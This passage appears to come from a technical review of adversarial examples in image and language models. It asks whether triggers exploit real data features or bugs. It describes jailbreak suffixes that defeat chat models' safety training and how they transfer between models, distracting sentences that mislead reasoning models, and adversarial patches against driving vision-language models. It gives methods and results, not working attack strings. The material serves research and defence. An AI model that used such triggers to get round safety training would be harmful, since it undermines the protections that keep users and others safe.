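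To see how models read the strings, Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time and measured the effect on the model's final activations. Tokens that also occurred in the original text tended to matter most, and the rest had little effect. This agrees with Rakotonirina and colleagues' findings on keywords and fillers. Duan and colleagues also compared the activations for the unnatural and original passages as the model read the question that followed. The activations became much more similar once the model reached the words specific to the question. Duan and colleagues infer that the model uses the question to work out how the keywords fit together. Some of this convergence would probably happen anyway, because both inputs end with the same question.

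### Training on unnatural instructions

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models can learn from unnatural text. They used LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written instructions and answers for turning a raw language model into an assistant. They shortened the instructions, replaced each one with an unnatural version, and left the answers in plain English. They trained three models on this set and a second copy of each on the shortened instructions in plain English.

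GPT-4o compared the two copies' responses to ordinary requests, with a correction for length. The copies trained on unnatural instructions won 49.8% of comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B. A 50% win rate would mean the two kinds of instruction were equally good for training.

These figures suggest that a model can learn as much from gibberish as from English, although a raw language model already knows a great deal and could learn how an assistant responds from the answers alone. Duan and colleagues tested this by training more copies, some with empty instructions and some with random tokens. They report that both kinds did much worse in the comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The table shows average scores on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers.

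| Model | Plain English instructions | Unnatural instructions | Empty instructions | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7% | 54.7% | 51.6% | 49.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5% | 60.5% | 58.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.0% | 74.8% | 63.1% | 62.7% |

Training with unnatural instructions beat training with empty ones by almost 12 percentage points for Llama-3-70B, the largest model, but by only 2 to 3 points for the two smaller models. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did better after training with empty instructions (57.9%) than with plain English ones (54.5%). So the near-even win rates overstate how much the models learned from the unnatural text itself, although the result for Llama-3-70B is hard to explain unless that text carried usable meaning.

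Duan and colleagues also tested whether models can get better at reading such text. They trained models on GSM8K problems in different forms and tested them on new problems in unnatural form. Average accuracy was 31.8% after training on unnatural problems, 20.6% after training on plain English ones, and 14.5% after training with the problems left blank. The strings therefore have regularities of their own that a model can learn and apply to strings it has not seen.

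### Where the parallel with images fails

This work resembles the experiments in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on perturbed, relabelled images. In both, a model learns something useful from data that look wrong to people, but the experiments support different conclusions.

Ilyas and colleagues chose perturbations that caused errors. Nothing in the procedure required a perturbation towards "cat" to contain anything true about cats, so it was informative that a new network could learn about real cats from it. Duan and colleagues wanted strings that preserved meaning, so they started from the original words and kept the changes that helped models recover the original text. It is therefore unsurprising that models could use the results.

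In the fixed-class image experiment, the visible object also always pointed to the wrong answer, so the new network had to learn from the faint pattern. People can see the keywords that survive in the unnatural instructions, and these point to the correct answer, so a model can learn from them without using any pattern hidden from people. The new image networks were also trained from scratch, whereas the language models had already learned English.

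A closer equivalent to the wrong-label experiment would train a new model on texts that contain error-causing triggers, labelled with the wrong answers those triggers produce. Duan and colleagues did not do this. Their strings show that text people cannot read can still be meaningful to models, which makes the feature view of triggers more plausible but does not establish it.

### "Bugs that induce features"

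Some triggers defeat the safety training that teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Between the Bars* (2024) describes such strings as bugs that induce features, and reports that to the model they are very unlike normal text, even compared with strings of similar meaning. According to an account of the work, the comparison strings were made by replacing each token with its nearest neighbour in meaning. A simple clustering method could largely separate the two kinds of string, without labels, by the activations they caused.

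These strings were still similar in meaning to the outputs they produced, and the researchers could make a model more or less susceptible to them by changing its activations directly. So a string can activate real features of the model without being a feature of the data, since nothing like it occurs in ordinary writing. The superposition account predicts this, because overlapping directions would let unrelated tokens activate a feature together. But so does the simpler idea that the string contains a few words weakly related to the output, as the similarity between strings and outputs suggests.

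*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks on safety training suppress certain attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, but leave the model's safety features in place. Zhao, Li and colleagues argue in *Unleashing the Unseen* that nonsense strings may be features that can dominate a model's behaviour. A universal perturbation that dominates a photograph is a feature in the same sense. A string could have that power without predicting anything in ordinary text.

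### Irrelevant sentences in plain English

A trigger can also be an ordinary sentence. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their method, CatAttack, uses one language model to propose additions that mislead a cheaper, weaker model, then tries the successful ones on stronger models.

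When the researchers checked the altered problems that DeepSeek R1 got wrong, they found that the additions had preserved the original meaning in only 60% of them. From the rest of their analysis, they chose three sentences that could follow any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a particular number as the answer.

They tested the three sentences on 225 problems. DeepSeek R1's error rate was 1.5% without them and 4.5% with them. The rate for a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose by a similar factor, reaching 8.0%. But these higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If R1's ordinary mistakes were independent, three attempts at the unaltered problems would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. Mistakes tend to cluster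 on hard problems, so the actual rate is probably lower, but the comparison still exaggerates the sentences' effect.

The results for each sentence are more informative. They show how many times more often each model answered wrongly with the sentence added than without it.

| Sentence added | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
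| Suggested number | 2.0 | 1.24 |

The fact about cats, which gave the paper its title, had no measurable effect on R1. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's summary that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The other two sentences raised R1's error rate, but at such low rates the difference is only a few problems out of 225.

The additions also made some responses much longer. R1's response was more than twice its original length in 16.2% of cases, compared with 9.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 32.5% for the smaller model. (Response length also varies when a model answers the same problem twice, so the sentences may not be responsible for all of these cases.)

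One of R1's responses indicates how the suggested number can mislead the model. R1 correctly answered 61 when given only a problem about the length of a triangle's side. After Rajeev and colleagues added a question about whether the answer might be around 175, R1 made a mistake in its working and ran into contradictions. It then answered 175, citing the suggestion in the problem. This response was seven times as long as the original one.

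R1 was using the added sentence as evidence about the answer. In ordinary mathematics problems, almost all of the text is relevant, and a hint usually helps. A model could have learned to rely on such hints from real regularities in its training data, in which case this trigger would exploit a feature of the data, much as the question-answering triggers did. Rajeev and colleagues did not check the training data for this pattern. The advice about saving is harder to explain this way because it contains no answer to copy. It may just distract the model from the problem.

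## Whether transfer between models tells features from bugs

Many triggers also work on models that weren't used to create them, and Ilyas and colleagues take this transfer as evidence for the feature view. Fragile features are properties of the data, so two models trained on samples of the same data will probably learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that manipulates those features will then fool both models. If the perturbation instead exploited an accident of one model's weights, there would be no reason to expect a second model to share the weakness.

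Transfer may not distinguish features from bugs, because models trained alike may share mistakes as well as knowledge. Frei and colleagues proved that one perturbation can fool every network that a training method could converge to, even though an equally accurate network without this weakness exists. Interference between stored features could also produce shared mistakes. In an artificial task studied by Stevinson and colleagues, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of stored features became more similar.

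Transfer is better at ruling out features than at confirming them. A trigger that fails on a retrained copy of the same network, as Nakkiran's specially built perturbations did, probably exploits a bug. One that succeeds could exploit either a feature or a bug that the copies share, and the strength of this evidence depends on what else the two models have in common.

### Five architectures

Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation on five architectures. They trained each one on a fixed-class dataset made with a ResNet-50 network, in which only the perturbations point to the right class. To measure transfer, they also trained each architecture on ordinary data and counted how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The architectures that learned more about real photographs from the perturbed images were also fooled more often when trained on ordinary data.

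The correlation between transfer and a new network's accuracy on real photographs is better evidence of real features than transfer alone. A shared fault could explain why a second network makes the same error, but learning that fault would not help a new network classify real photographs. If transfer came only from shared faults, there would be no obvious reason for it to rise with accuracy.

Still, five architectures are a small sample, and similarity to ResNet-50 could raise both numbers. An architecture that processes images in much the same way might learn ResNet-50's features easily and also repeat its faults. The result suggests that shared features contribute to transfer, but it doesn't measure how much of the transfer they cause.

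The attacks that Li and colleagues studied transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Both views can explain this, because a training method could determine which real features a network learns as easily as which faults it develops.

### Universal perturbations transfer less

Park and colleagues used transfer to estimate how much universal perturbations exploit features that networks share. They made ordinary and universal perturbations on a ResNet-18, then tried them on a second ResNet-18 with different starting weights and on a VGG16. A transfer counted only if the new network chose the attacker's target class. They left out images on which the perturbation had failed against the original network, since universal perturbations fail there more often than ordinary ones.

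Ordinary perturbations transferred to both networks more often than universal ones did, for all ten target classes. This agrees with the paper's finding that new networks learn much less from universal perturbations than from ordinary ones.

Another of their tests suggests that some of the signal in universal perturbations is specific to the architecture. They trained a linear classifier on frozen features, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs depended on which network the features came from.

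| Source of the frozen features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The attacked ResNet-18 | 36.9% |
| A ResNet-18 with different starting weights | 35.0% |
| A VGG16 | 26.4% |

Changing the starting weights lowered the score by about 2 percentage points, and changing the architecture lowered it by almost 9 more. Some of the second drop may only mean that VGG16's features suit this kind of classifier less well. If universal perturbations worked purely through accidents of one training run, the second ResNet-18 should have done much worse than the first.

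Measured transfer also depends on what counts as a success. If any error counted, Zhang and colleagues' sea lion perturbation would look highly transferable, even though other networks rarely labeled the perturbed images "sea lion".

### Text triggers on models they were not made for

In natural language inference, word counts already show which pattern in the data a trigger uses, so we can check how well triggers transfer when a data feature is present. Wallace and colleagues used two models to find one-word triggers and held out a third for testing, which used ELMo, a method that represents each word differently depending on its context. Adding "nobody" cut the third model's accuracy on entailments from 90.9% to 0.5%. Averaged over five trigger words, its accuracy fell by 90.3 percentage points, slightly more than the 88.7 and 89.0 points lost by the two models used in the search.

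Transfer was almost complete here, as the feature view predicts. But all three models were trained on SNLI, where "nobody" signals contradiction because of the habits of the people who wrote the dataset's sentences. When models share a dataset, transfer between them can't show whether a pattern helps with the task in general or is an artifact of that dataset.

The question-answering triggers transferred much less evenly. Wallace and colleagues made them for BiDAF and tested them on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two versions of BiDAF that represent words differently. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's exact false answer.

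| Type of question | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

The "why" trigger succeeded more often against the ELMo model than against BiDAF, the model it was made for. The gap was 18 percentage points on 155 "why" questions, which is unlikely to be chance. An accident of BiDAF's weights would not explain why a different model was more vulnerable.

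Wallace and colleagues then deleted words from the triggers. Every deletion made a trigger less successful against BiDAF, but some made it more successful against the ELMo model. Without the word "known" and some punctuation, the "why" trigger succeeded against the ELMo model 72.9% of the time. The researchers chose the deletions by testing them on that model, so this figure doesn't measure transfer alone. But it suggests that a single trigger can contain both kinds of pattern. The shortened version kept "because", the word most strongly associated with answers to "why" questions, and lost pieces that helped only against BiDAF.

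They also searched for triggers that worked on two copies of BiDAF with different random starting weights. This search found the same "why" trigger. For the other three types of question, the new triggers were less successful against BiDAF but transferred better in seven of nine cases. Success against the character-based model on "who" questions, for example, rose from 15.4% to 33.5%. Adding the second copy seems to have removed some of what the copies did not share. Nakkiran had used extra copies of a network for the opposite purpose, to remove whatever they shared.

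The trigger that made GPT-2 produce racist text worked almost as well on the larger version, but the two models belong to the same family, so they could share faults as well as features. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that, for each task, they attacked models trained on the same dataset, and they suggest looking for triggers that work across datasets or even tasks.

### Chat models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested 13 open models and found that triggers, nonsense strings that defeat chat models' safety training, transfer inconsistently from one model to another. Some earlier results had led researchers to believe that such strings transfer to almost any chat model. In three of the 13 models, triggers made with the model combinations that had seemed most promising in the earlier work did not increase harmful responses on average.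 Transfer was unreliable even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

Whether triggers transferred depended heavily on how developers had trained the models for safety. Six of the 13 models had learned from comparisons between better and worse responses, a method called preference optimisation, and triggers almost never transferred to them. Triggers transferred more often to models that had only learned to imitate examples of good responses, though not to all of them.

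This difference did not simply reflect how often the models refused ordinary harmful requests. Meade and colleagues trained one model to imitate the responses of a Llama 2 chat model. Without a trigger, the imitator gave harmful responses to 0.2% of requests and the Llama 2 model to 0%, but triggers made for the imitator worked much more easily than those made for the Llama 2 model.

"Universal" in their title refers to transfer between models. Many of the triggers were universal across requests. If a trigger worked on one of the imitation-trained models, it usually also worked on that model for new requests, including requests about subjects that weren't used in the search. A trigger can therefore exploit something general in one model that other models lack.

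This is evidence that not all such triggers exploit features that every language model learns from text, but it does not show that they exploit bugs. A model could respond to the same pattern and still refuse because its safety training is stronger. Some of the triggers also barely worked on the models they were made for, so there was little success to transfer. On the larger Llama 2 model, they raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of only 4 percentage points. Meade and colleagues also used only one search method and stopped each search after 24 hours.

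In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that strings made on a Llama 3.2 model worked better on a Qwen model than strings made on the Qwen model worked on the Llama model. Success depended mainly on how far a string moved the activations along a direction associated with refusal, and only weakly on whether the requests had similar meanings. The strings therefore seem to act on a feature that several models share, but they need not contain any pattern that predicts something in ordinary text.

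### Recent models with shared parts

Modern models often share components or ancestors, which makes transfer harder to interpret. Rajeev and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to find their distracting sentences. V3 shares a base model with DeepSeek R1, and the smaller model they tested was trained on R1's outputs. The sentences' success on these three models therefore does not provide three independent confirmations that they exploit a common pattern in mathematical text.

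Misleading text can also transfer between less closely related models. *Seirênes* (2026) describes a small model, based on Qwen3, that writes a misleading hint for each mathematics problem, and reports that the hints also mislead GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The hints typically start with a correct step and then introduce a subtle error, which the target model builds on. They are not universal triggers, since each problem gets its own hint. But they show that text can transfer because it makes a plausible but false argument, which is a simpler cause than a hidden feature or a shared fault.

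For models that process both images and language, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested three driving models in a simulator. They placed printed-style patches on a bus shelter or a billboard and measured how often each model recommended a chosen unsafe action. They defined the transfer rate from model i to model j as

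$$T_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ii}}$$

Here A_ij is the success rate on model j of a patch made for model i, and A_ii is its success rate on model i. The reported transfer rates in the bus shelter scenario range from 73% to 91%. The patch made for the LeapVAD model succeeded 71.7% of the time on LeapVAD and 72.1% of the time on another model, OmniDrive. By the paper's definition, that is a transfer rate of 101%, but the reported rate is 85%.

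With the corrected figure, average transfer is higher between LeapVAD and OmniDrive than between LeapVAD and the third model, Dolphins. This contradicts Fernandez and colleagues' argument that transfer is strongest between LeapVAD and Dolphins, which both have vision components based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. OmniDrive's vision component is also a relative of CLIP, so the three models are not fully independent. Fernandez and colleagues attribute 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to the vision components, which fits the reply that the same attack can work on several models because they share parts. The comparison runs had no patch, so some of the effect could come from any unfamiliar, eye-catching picture by the road.

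### Transfer that would discriminate

Transfer between architectures is the easiest kind to test. It can rule out a quirk of one architecture as the cause, but it doesn't settle whether triggers reveal real features. Models trained on the same images or sentences may all have picked up the same dataset artifact or fitted the same wrong labels.

Training the models on independently collected datasets would make a stronger test. Splitting one dataset in half would give two models different mislabelled examples, but both halves would still reflect the habits of the same collectors. If a "bird" perturbation also made a network with a different architecture, trained on photographs collected by other people, classify images as "bird", then a dataset artifact or a fault of one architecture would be an unlikely explanation. Interference would still be possible, because similar data could lead both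 networks to arrange their features similarly. Researchers could check for this by training a new network on the perturbation and testing whether it learns anything about real birds.

With text, researchers could change the correlation directly by rebalancing SNLI so that "nobody" appeared equally often with every label, then retraining the same architecture. If the trigger worked because the models had learned the correlation, it should become much weaker. If it still worked, the cause would have to be something else, such as the word's meaning or a fault in how the model processes it.

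Transfer between tasks could also help tell features from bugs, because a real feature should affect some tasks more than others. A pattern that predicts birds should affect a model that writes captions for photographs but have little effect on one that judges whether a photograph is blurred. The strings that Soor and colleagues made lowered accuracy on tasks as different as sentiment and physical reasoning, so by this standard they look more like a general disruption than a feature.

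## Whether image models can lose their triggers and keep their accuracy

The feature view predicts that a model will lose accuracy when it stops responding to universal perturbations, while the bug view predicts little or no loss. Networks trained to resist attacks usually lose accuracy on ordinary images, and they lose less when trained to resist only universal perturbations. The feature view is not the only explanation for either result.

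### A model in which robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves the feature view's prediction for a simple kind of data. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.02 times the label.

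The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But if a classifier averages all 10,000, most of the randomness cancels out. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean of 0.02 is two standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.04 against the label moves the mean of this average from 0.02 to −0.02, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The shift is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in each feature, and far too small to reverse the strong feature.

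Subtracting 0.04 from every weak feature pushes any input labelled +1 towards −1. The attacker can do this without looking at the input, so it is a universal perturbation, and it consists entirely of patterns that predict the label. The table shows how three classifiers would perform on such data.

| Features used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak features only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
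| All features, weighted as well as possible | about 99% | about 10% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

Making the best classifier robust therefore costs about 4 percentage points. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier can avoid the trade-off. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is at most δ, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

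The bound applies when the attacker can shift each feature by at least twice the weak features' mean. With p = 0.95, the fraction p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can't exceed 76%.

The factor of 19 arises because ordinary and attacked inputs can look the same but have different labels. In ordinary data, an input whose strong feature is +1 while its weak features lean towards −1 has the label −1, so its strong feature is wrong. An attacker can produce identical-looking inputs from those with label +1 and a correct strong feature, which are 19 times as common. The classifier must give both kinds of input the same answer, so it misclassifies the common attacked inputs if it classifies the rare ordinary ones correctly. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution.

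Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. A classifier that used only features fairly well correlated with the label was robust without adversarial training. As they added features with weaker correlations, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

### Removing the directions that universal perturbations use

A more direct test is to remove the relevant patterns from ordinary images and see whether a trained network still classifies the images correctly. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, came close to doing this. They built on Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' finding that decision boundaries curve sharply along a few directions shared by many images. In one network, moving an image along such a direction added faint diamond-shaped striping, and the network labelled almost any striped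 image "frog".

Jetley and colleagues split each image into components along different directions, kept only those along a chosen set of directions, and gave the result to the network without retraining it. When they kept the directions along which the network's decision boundary curved most sharply, a relatively small set was often enough for the network to classify images almost as well as before. The directions along which the boundary was flattest contributed much less. Universal perturbations, and attacks tailored to single images, were concentrated in the directions that the network needed for classification. Attacks confined to the other directions needed much larger changes to fool the network.

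Part of this result is almost automatic, because a network that responds strongly to adding a pattern will usually respond to removing it. But a strong response can still be wrong. Keeping the curved directions would not have preserved accuracy if they had been meaningless in natural images. They also worked about as well on test images as on training images, so the network had not simply overfitted to them.

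This is the best evidence that image models rely on the kind of pattern that universal perturbations contain. But it concerns whole sets of directions, so some individual directions could still be useless. The filtered images were also unlike anything the networks had trained on, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. And because Jetley and colleagues did not retrain the networks, we can't tell from this test whether a different network could manage without these directions.

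They also tried a cruder way of discarding information. They shrank 2,000 ImageNet photographs, enlarged them to their original size, and gave them to AlexNet, an early image classifier. They tailored the attacks to each image and made them for AlexNet without the shrinking step.

| Width after shrinking | Clean accuracy | Labels changed by the attack | Same attack, twice as strong | Same attack, ten times as strong |
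|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (original) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.8% | 32.8% | 77.3% | 97.7% |
| 150 pixels | 53.5% | 35.6% | 58.4% | 95.7% |
| 100 pixels | 48.1% | 41.7% | 49.3% | 88.3% |

Shrinking the images slightly blocked two thirds of the attacks and lowered accuracy by 2 points, but making the same perturbations stronger restored most of their effect. Even at ten times the strength, their norm was only about 2% of the image's. Attacks designed for the shrunken images worked as well as the original attacks had on the original network. Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must reduce its accuracy, unless the network learns to use its features in a more sophisticated way.

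### The measured cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training lets the network change which features it uses. The early figures come from several image datasets. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained networks on four of them, including SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The attack limit is the most that an attack may change any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1.

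| Images | Attack limit | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 95.9% | 91.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.8% | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 93.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% |

The loss in accuracy ranges from zero for handwritten digits to 10 points for CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet task, *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) reported a fall from 81.7% to 78.2% when a medium-sized network was trained only on attacked images.

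(An older comparison pointed the same way without any adversarial training. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) examined 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones.)

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) tested TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training that penalises a network when small changes to a training image change its output. TRADES still lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 11 points.

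Tsipras and colleagues varied the number of training images and found that with very few, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. As they added more images, the advantage shrank and then became a disadvantage. This doesn't fit well with one possible explanation for robust networks' lower accuracy, that they just need more data. It is what the researchers' model would predict, since a network can use thousands of weak features only once it has enough data to learn them.

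### Training against universal perturbations only

New networks learn much less from universal perturbations than from tailored ones (23.2% against 74.5% accuracy in Park and colleagues' main test). If universal perturbations carry so little useful signal, a network should lose less accuracy by ignoring them than by ignoring tailored ones.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by keeping a single perturbation throughout training. At each step they updated the perturbation to raise the network's loss and the network to lower that loss. They then computed new universal perturbations against each finished network, changing pixel values by up to 8 out of 255.

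| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Against tailored perturbations | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Against a universal perturbation | 94.3% | 91.6% |

Training models to resist universal perturbations lowered their accuracy on clean images by about 1 point, compared with 8 points for training against perturbations tailored to each image. AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell further, by 7 points, from 56.4% to 49.5%, and its accuracy under attack was still only 42.0%. ResNet-101, a much larger network, reached 74.4% under universal attack after the same kind of training, so AlexNet's loss may have had more to do with its limited capacity than with the perturbations.

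*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) instead trained networks on groups of images that had to share a perturbation, with 64 images per group for CIFAR-10 and 32 for ImageNet. It measured robustness by searching for the smallest pixel change with which one universal perturbation could make the network wrong 75% of the time.

Their results let us compare the kinds of training more fairly, by picking networks that resist universal perturbations equally well and seeing how much accuracy they lost under each kind.

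| Images | Change needed to fool the network | Trained on tailored perturbations | Trained on shared perturbations | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38 out of 255 | 89.7% | 91.6% | 93.3% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 29 out of 255 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 77.6% |

(The networks with ordinary training were much easier to fool. They needed changes of only 15 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet.)

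Training on shared perturbations still reduces accuracy less than training on tailored ones, but by only 2 to 3 points. Some of the large difference in Shafahi and colleagues' results arises because the network trained on tailored perturbations was also learning to resist much harder attacks.

Mummadi and colleagues also found that networks could gain some protection with little or no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one protected network had a clean accuracy of 93.4%, slightly above the original network's, while the change needed to fool it rose from 15 to 23. On the ImageNet classes, the change needed rose from 8 to 15, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points. Some of the original networks' vulnerability to universal perturbations was therefore unnecessary for their accuracy. That part could have been a bug, or a feature that the network could easily replace.

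Sun and colleagues proposed the most recent of these defences, Democratic Training. They noticed that, in a network's deeper layers, a universal perturbation concentrates activity in fewer neurons, as if a few features were dominating the decision. To counter this, they altered ordinary images to produce similarly concentrated activity, then trained the network to classify the altered images correctly. The method needs at most 5% of the original training images.

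Across seven networks, the repair cut the success rate of universal perturbations aimed at a chosen class from 79.4% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by only about 2 points. But most of those perturbations had been computed for the unrepaired networks. New ones computed against six of the repaired networks succeeded 23.6% of the time on average, and 40.9% of the time on one network. Perturbations that only had to change the label succeeded 30% of the time. Accuracy fell so little partly because the method left some of the weakness in place.

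These studies show that resisting universal perturbations lowers accuracy less than resisting perturbations tailored to each image. But this is weaker evidence than it might seem that universal perturbations carry little signal. An attacker who can tailor a perturbation to each image can also use the same one every time, so a network that resists all tailored perturbations of a given size will also resist universal ones of that size, as Mummadi and colleagues prove. Learning to resist only the universal ones is an easier task, so we would expect it to lower accuracy less whatever the perturbations contain.

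In Tsipras and colleagues' model, one fixed shift does as much damage to a class as attacks tailored to each input. Training against either would make the classifier give up the weak features and lose about 4 points of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks lost much less accuracy when trained against universal perturbations than when trained against tailored ones. The size of that difference suggests that most of their useful fragile features are not ones that a single pattern can reverse on every image.

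Mummadi and colleagues argue that a perturbation tailored to one image can add patterns of the target class and also erase details of the original, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can't erase details, because it has to work on images the attacker has never seen. A network trained against universal perturbations can therefore keep using delicate details that a tailored attack would destroy. This fits their results on street scenes, where training on shared perturbations gave more protection against universal attacks and less against tailored ones.

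Mummadi and colleagues' results also make Jetley and colleagues' conclusion less certain. Universal perturbations made networks with ordinary training predict the same wrong class almost every time, which Jetley and colleagues attribute to directions tied to particular classes. In the defended networks, the wrong predictions were spread over many more classes. Mummadi and colleagues suggest repeating Jetley and colleagues' analysis on defended networks, which may have learned to use those directions differently.

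### Are the classes too close together?

Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inherent in image data. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image of a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual limit of 0.031 on how much an attack can change any pixel value. The other three datasets also had wide gaps between classes after they removed a few duplicated or very noisy images.

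If any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfect classifier exists. It assigns an image x to the class

$$g(x) \;=\; \arg\min_i \; \mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

where 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all possible images in class i. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays the same. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, by contrast, the classes overlap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak ones can take any value. Yang and colleagues consider such data unrealistic.

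This reply is weaker than it looks, because a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' model would pass the same test. With 10,000 independent weak features, two inputs will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one of them, while the attacker can shift each feature by only 0.04. The sampled classes would look well separated, yet the theorem still applies. A gap between the images in a dataset shows that some classifier is both accurate and robust on those images, but not that anyone could learn a classifier that is also accurate and robust on new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the sampled images, though they still expect high accuracy and robustness to be achievable.

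The accuracy that models lose when they are made robust also doesn't track the distance between classes. The loss was more than twice as large on CIFAR-10 as on SVHN, although the classes in CIFAR-10 are further apart and the attack limit was the same.

Their experiments are a stronger argument. Under attack, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of new ones. This gap suggests that current methods generalise badly, which better training might fix. The researchers tried dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training. Combined with one robust training method, dropout reduced the loss of accuracy on clean images from 3.5 points to 1.5 on SVHN, but only from 9.9 to 8.4 on CIFAR-10.

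### Adversarial examples that improve accuracy

Xie and colleagues raised accuracy with adversarial examples. They suspected that training on attacked images lowers accuracy because these images have different statistics from clean ones, so training on one kind prepares a network poorly for the other. They first tested this by training networks on attacked images and then finishing the training on clean ones. The medium-sized network came back to within 0.2 points of its ordinary accuracy, and a larger one ended up 0.3 points above its own ordinary accuracy.

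AdvProp trains a network on clean and attacked images together. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations according to their average and spread in each batch. AdvProp keeps separate versions of this step for clean and attacked images but shares the rest of the network. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a large network from 84.5% to 85.2%, and smaller networks gained less. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports a gain of 0.8 points for ResNet-50 in a separate implementation.

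AdvProp shows that adversarial examples are not harmful training data in themselves, but it doesn't show that a network can lose its triggers without losing accuracy. The final network processes every image with the batch normalisation made for clean images, and nothing in the method prevents it from relying on fragile patterns when it does so. A defender of the feature view could say that AdvProp works because the network learns some extra robust features while keeping its fragile ones.

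### What a loss of accuracy can show

The simplest alternative to the feature view is that robust training lowers accuracy because it gives the network a much harder function to learn. The network must give the same answer everywhere within a small region around each training image, instead of only having to be right at a single point. This might lower accuracy even if no fragile pattern in the data were useful.

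Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly, so the restraint did not stop it from fitting the data. It lost accuracy only on new images. This agrees with their diagnosis of poor generalisation, but we would also expect it if the feature view were right. A network that can no longer use fragile patterns, which generalise to new images, may have to memorise some of its training images instead.

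Interference between stored features could also make a robust network less accurate. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension. If a network must drop features to keep the rest from overlapping, it may lose accuracy even if the dropped features would have been perfectly robust in a larger network. The drop in clean accuracy with the robustified dataset is just as ambiguous.

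If a network became robust without losing accuracy, that would not refute the feature view either, provided that robust patterns could replace the fragile ones. This may be possible for handwritten digits.

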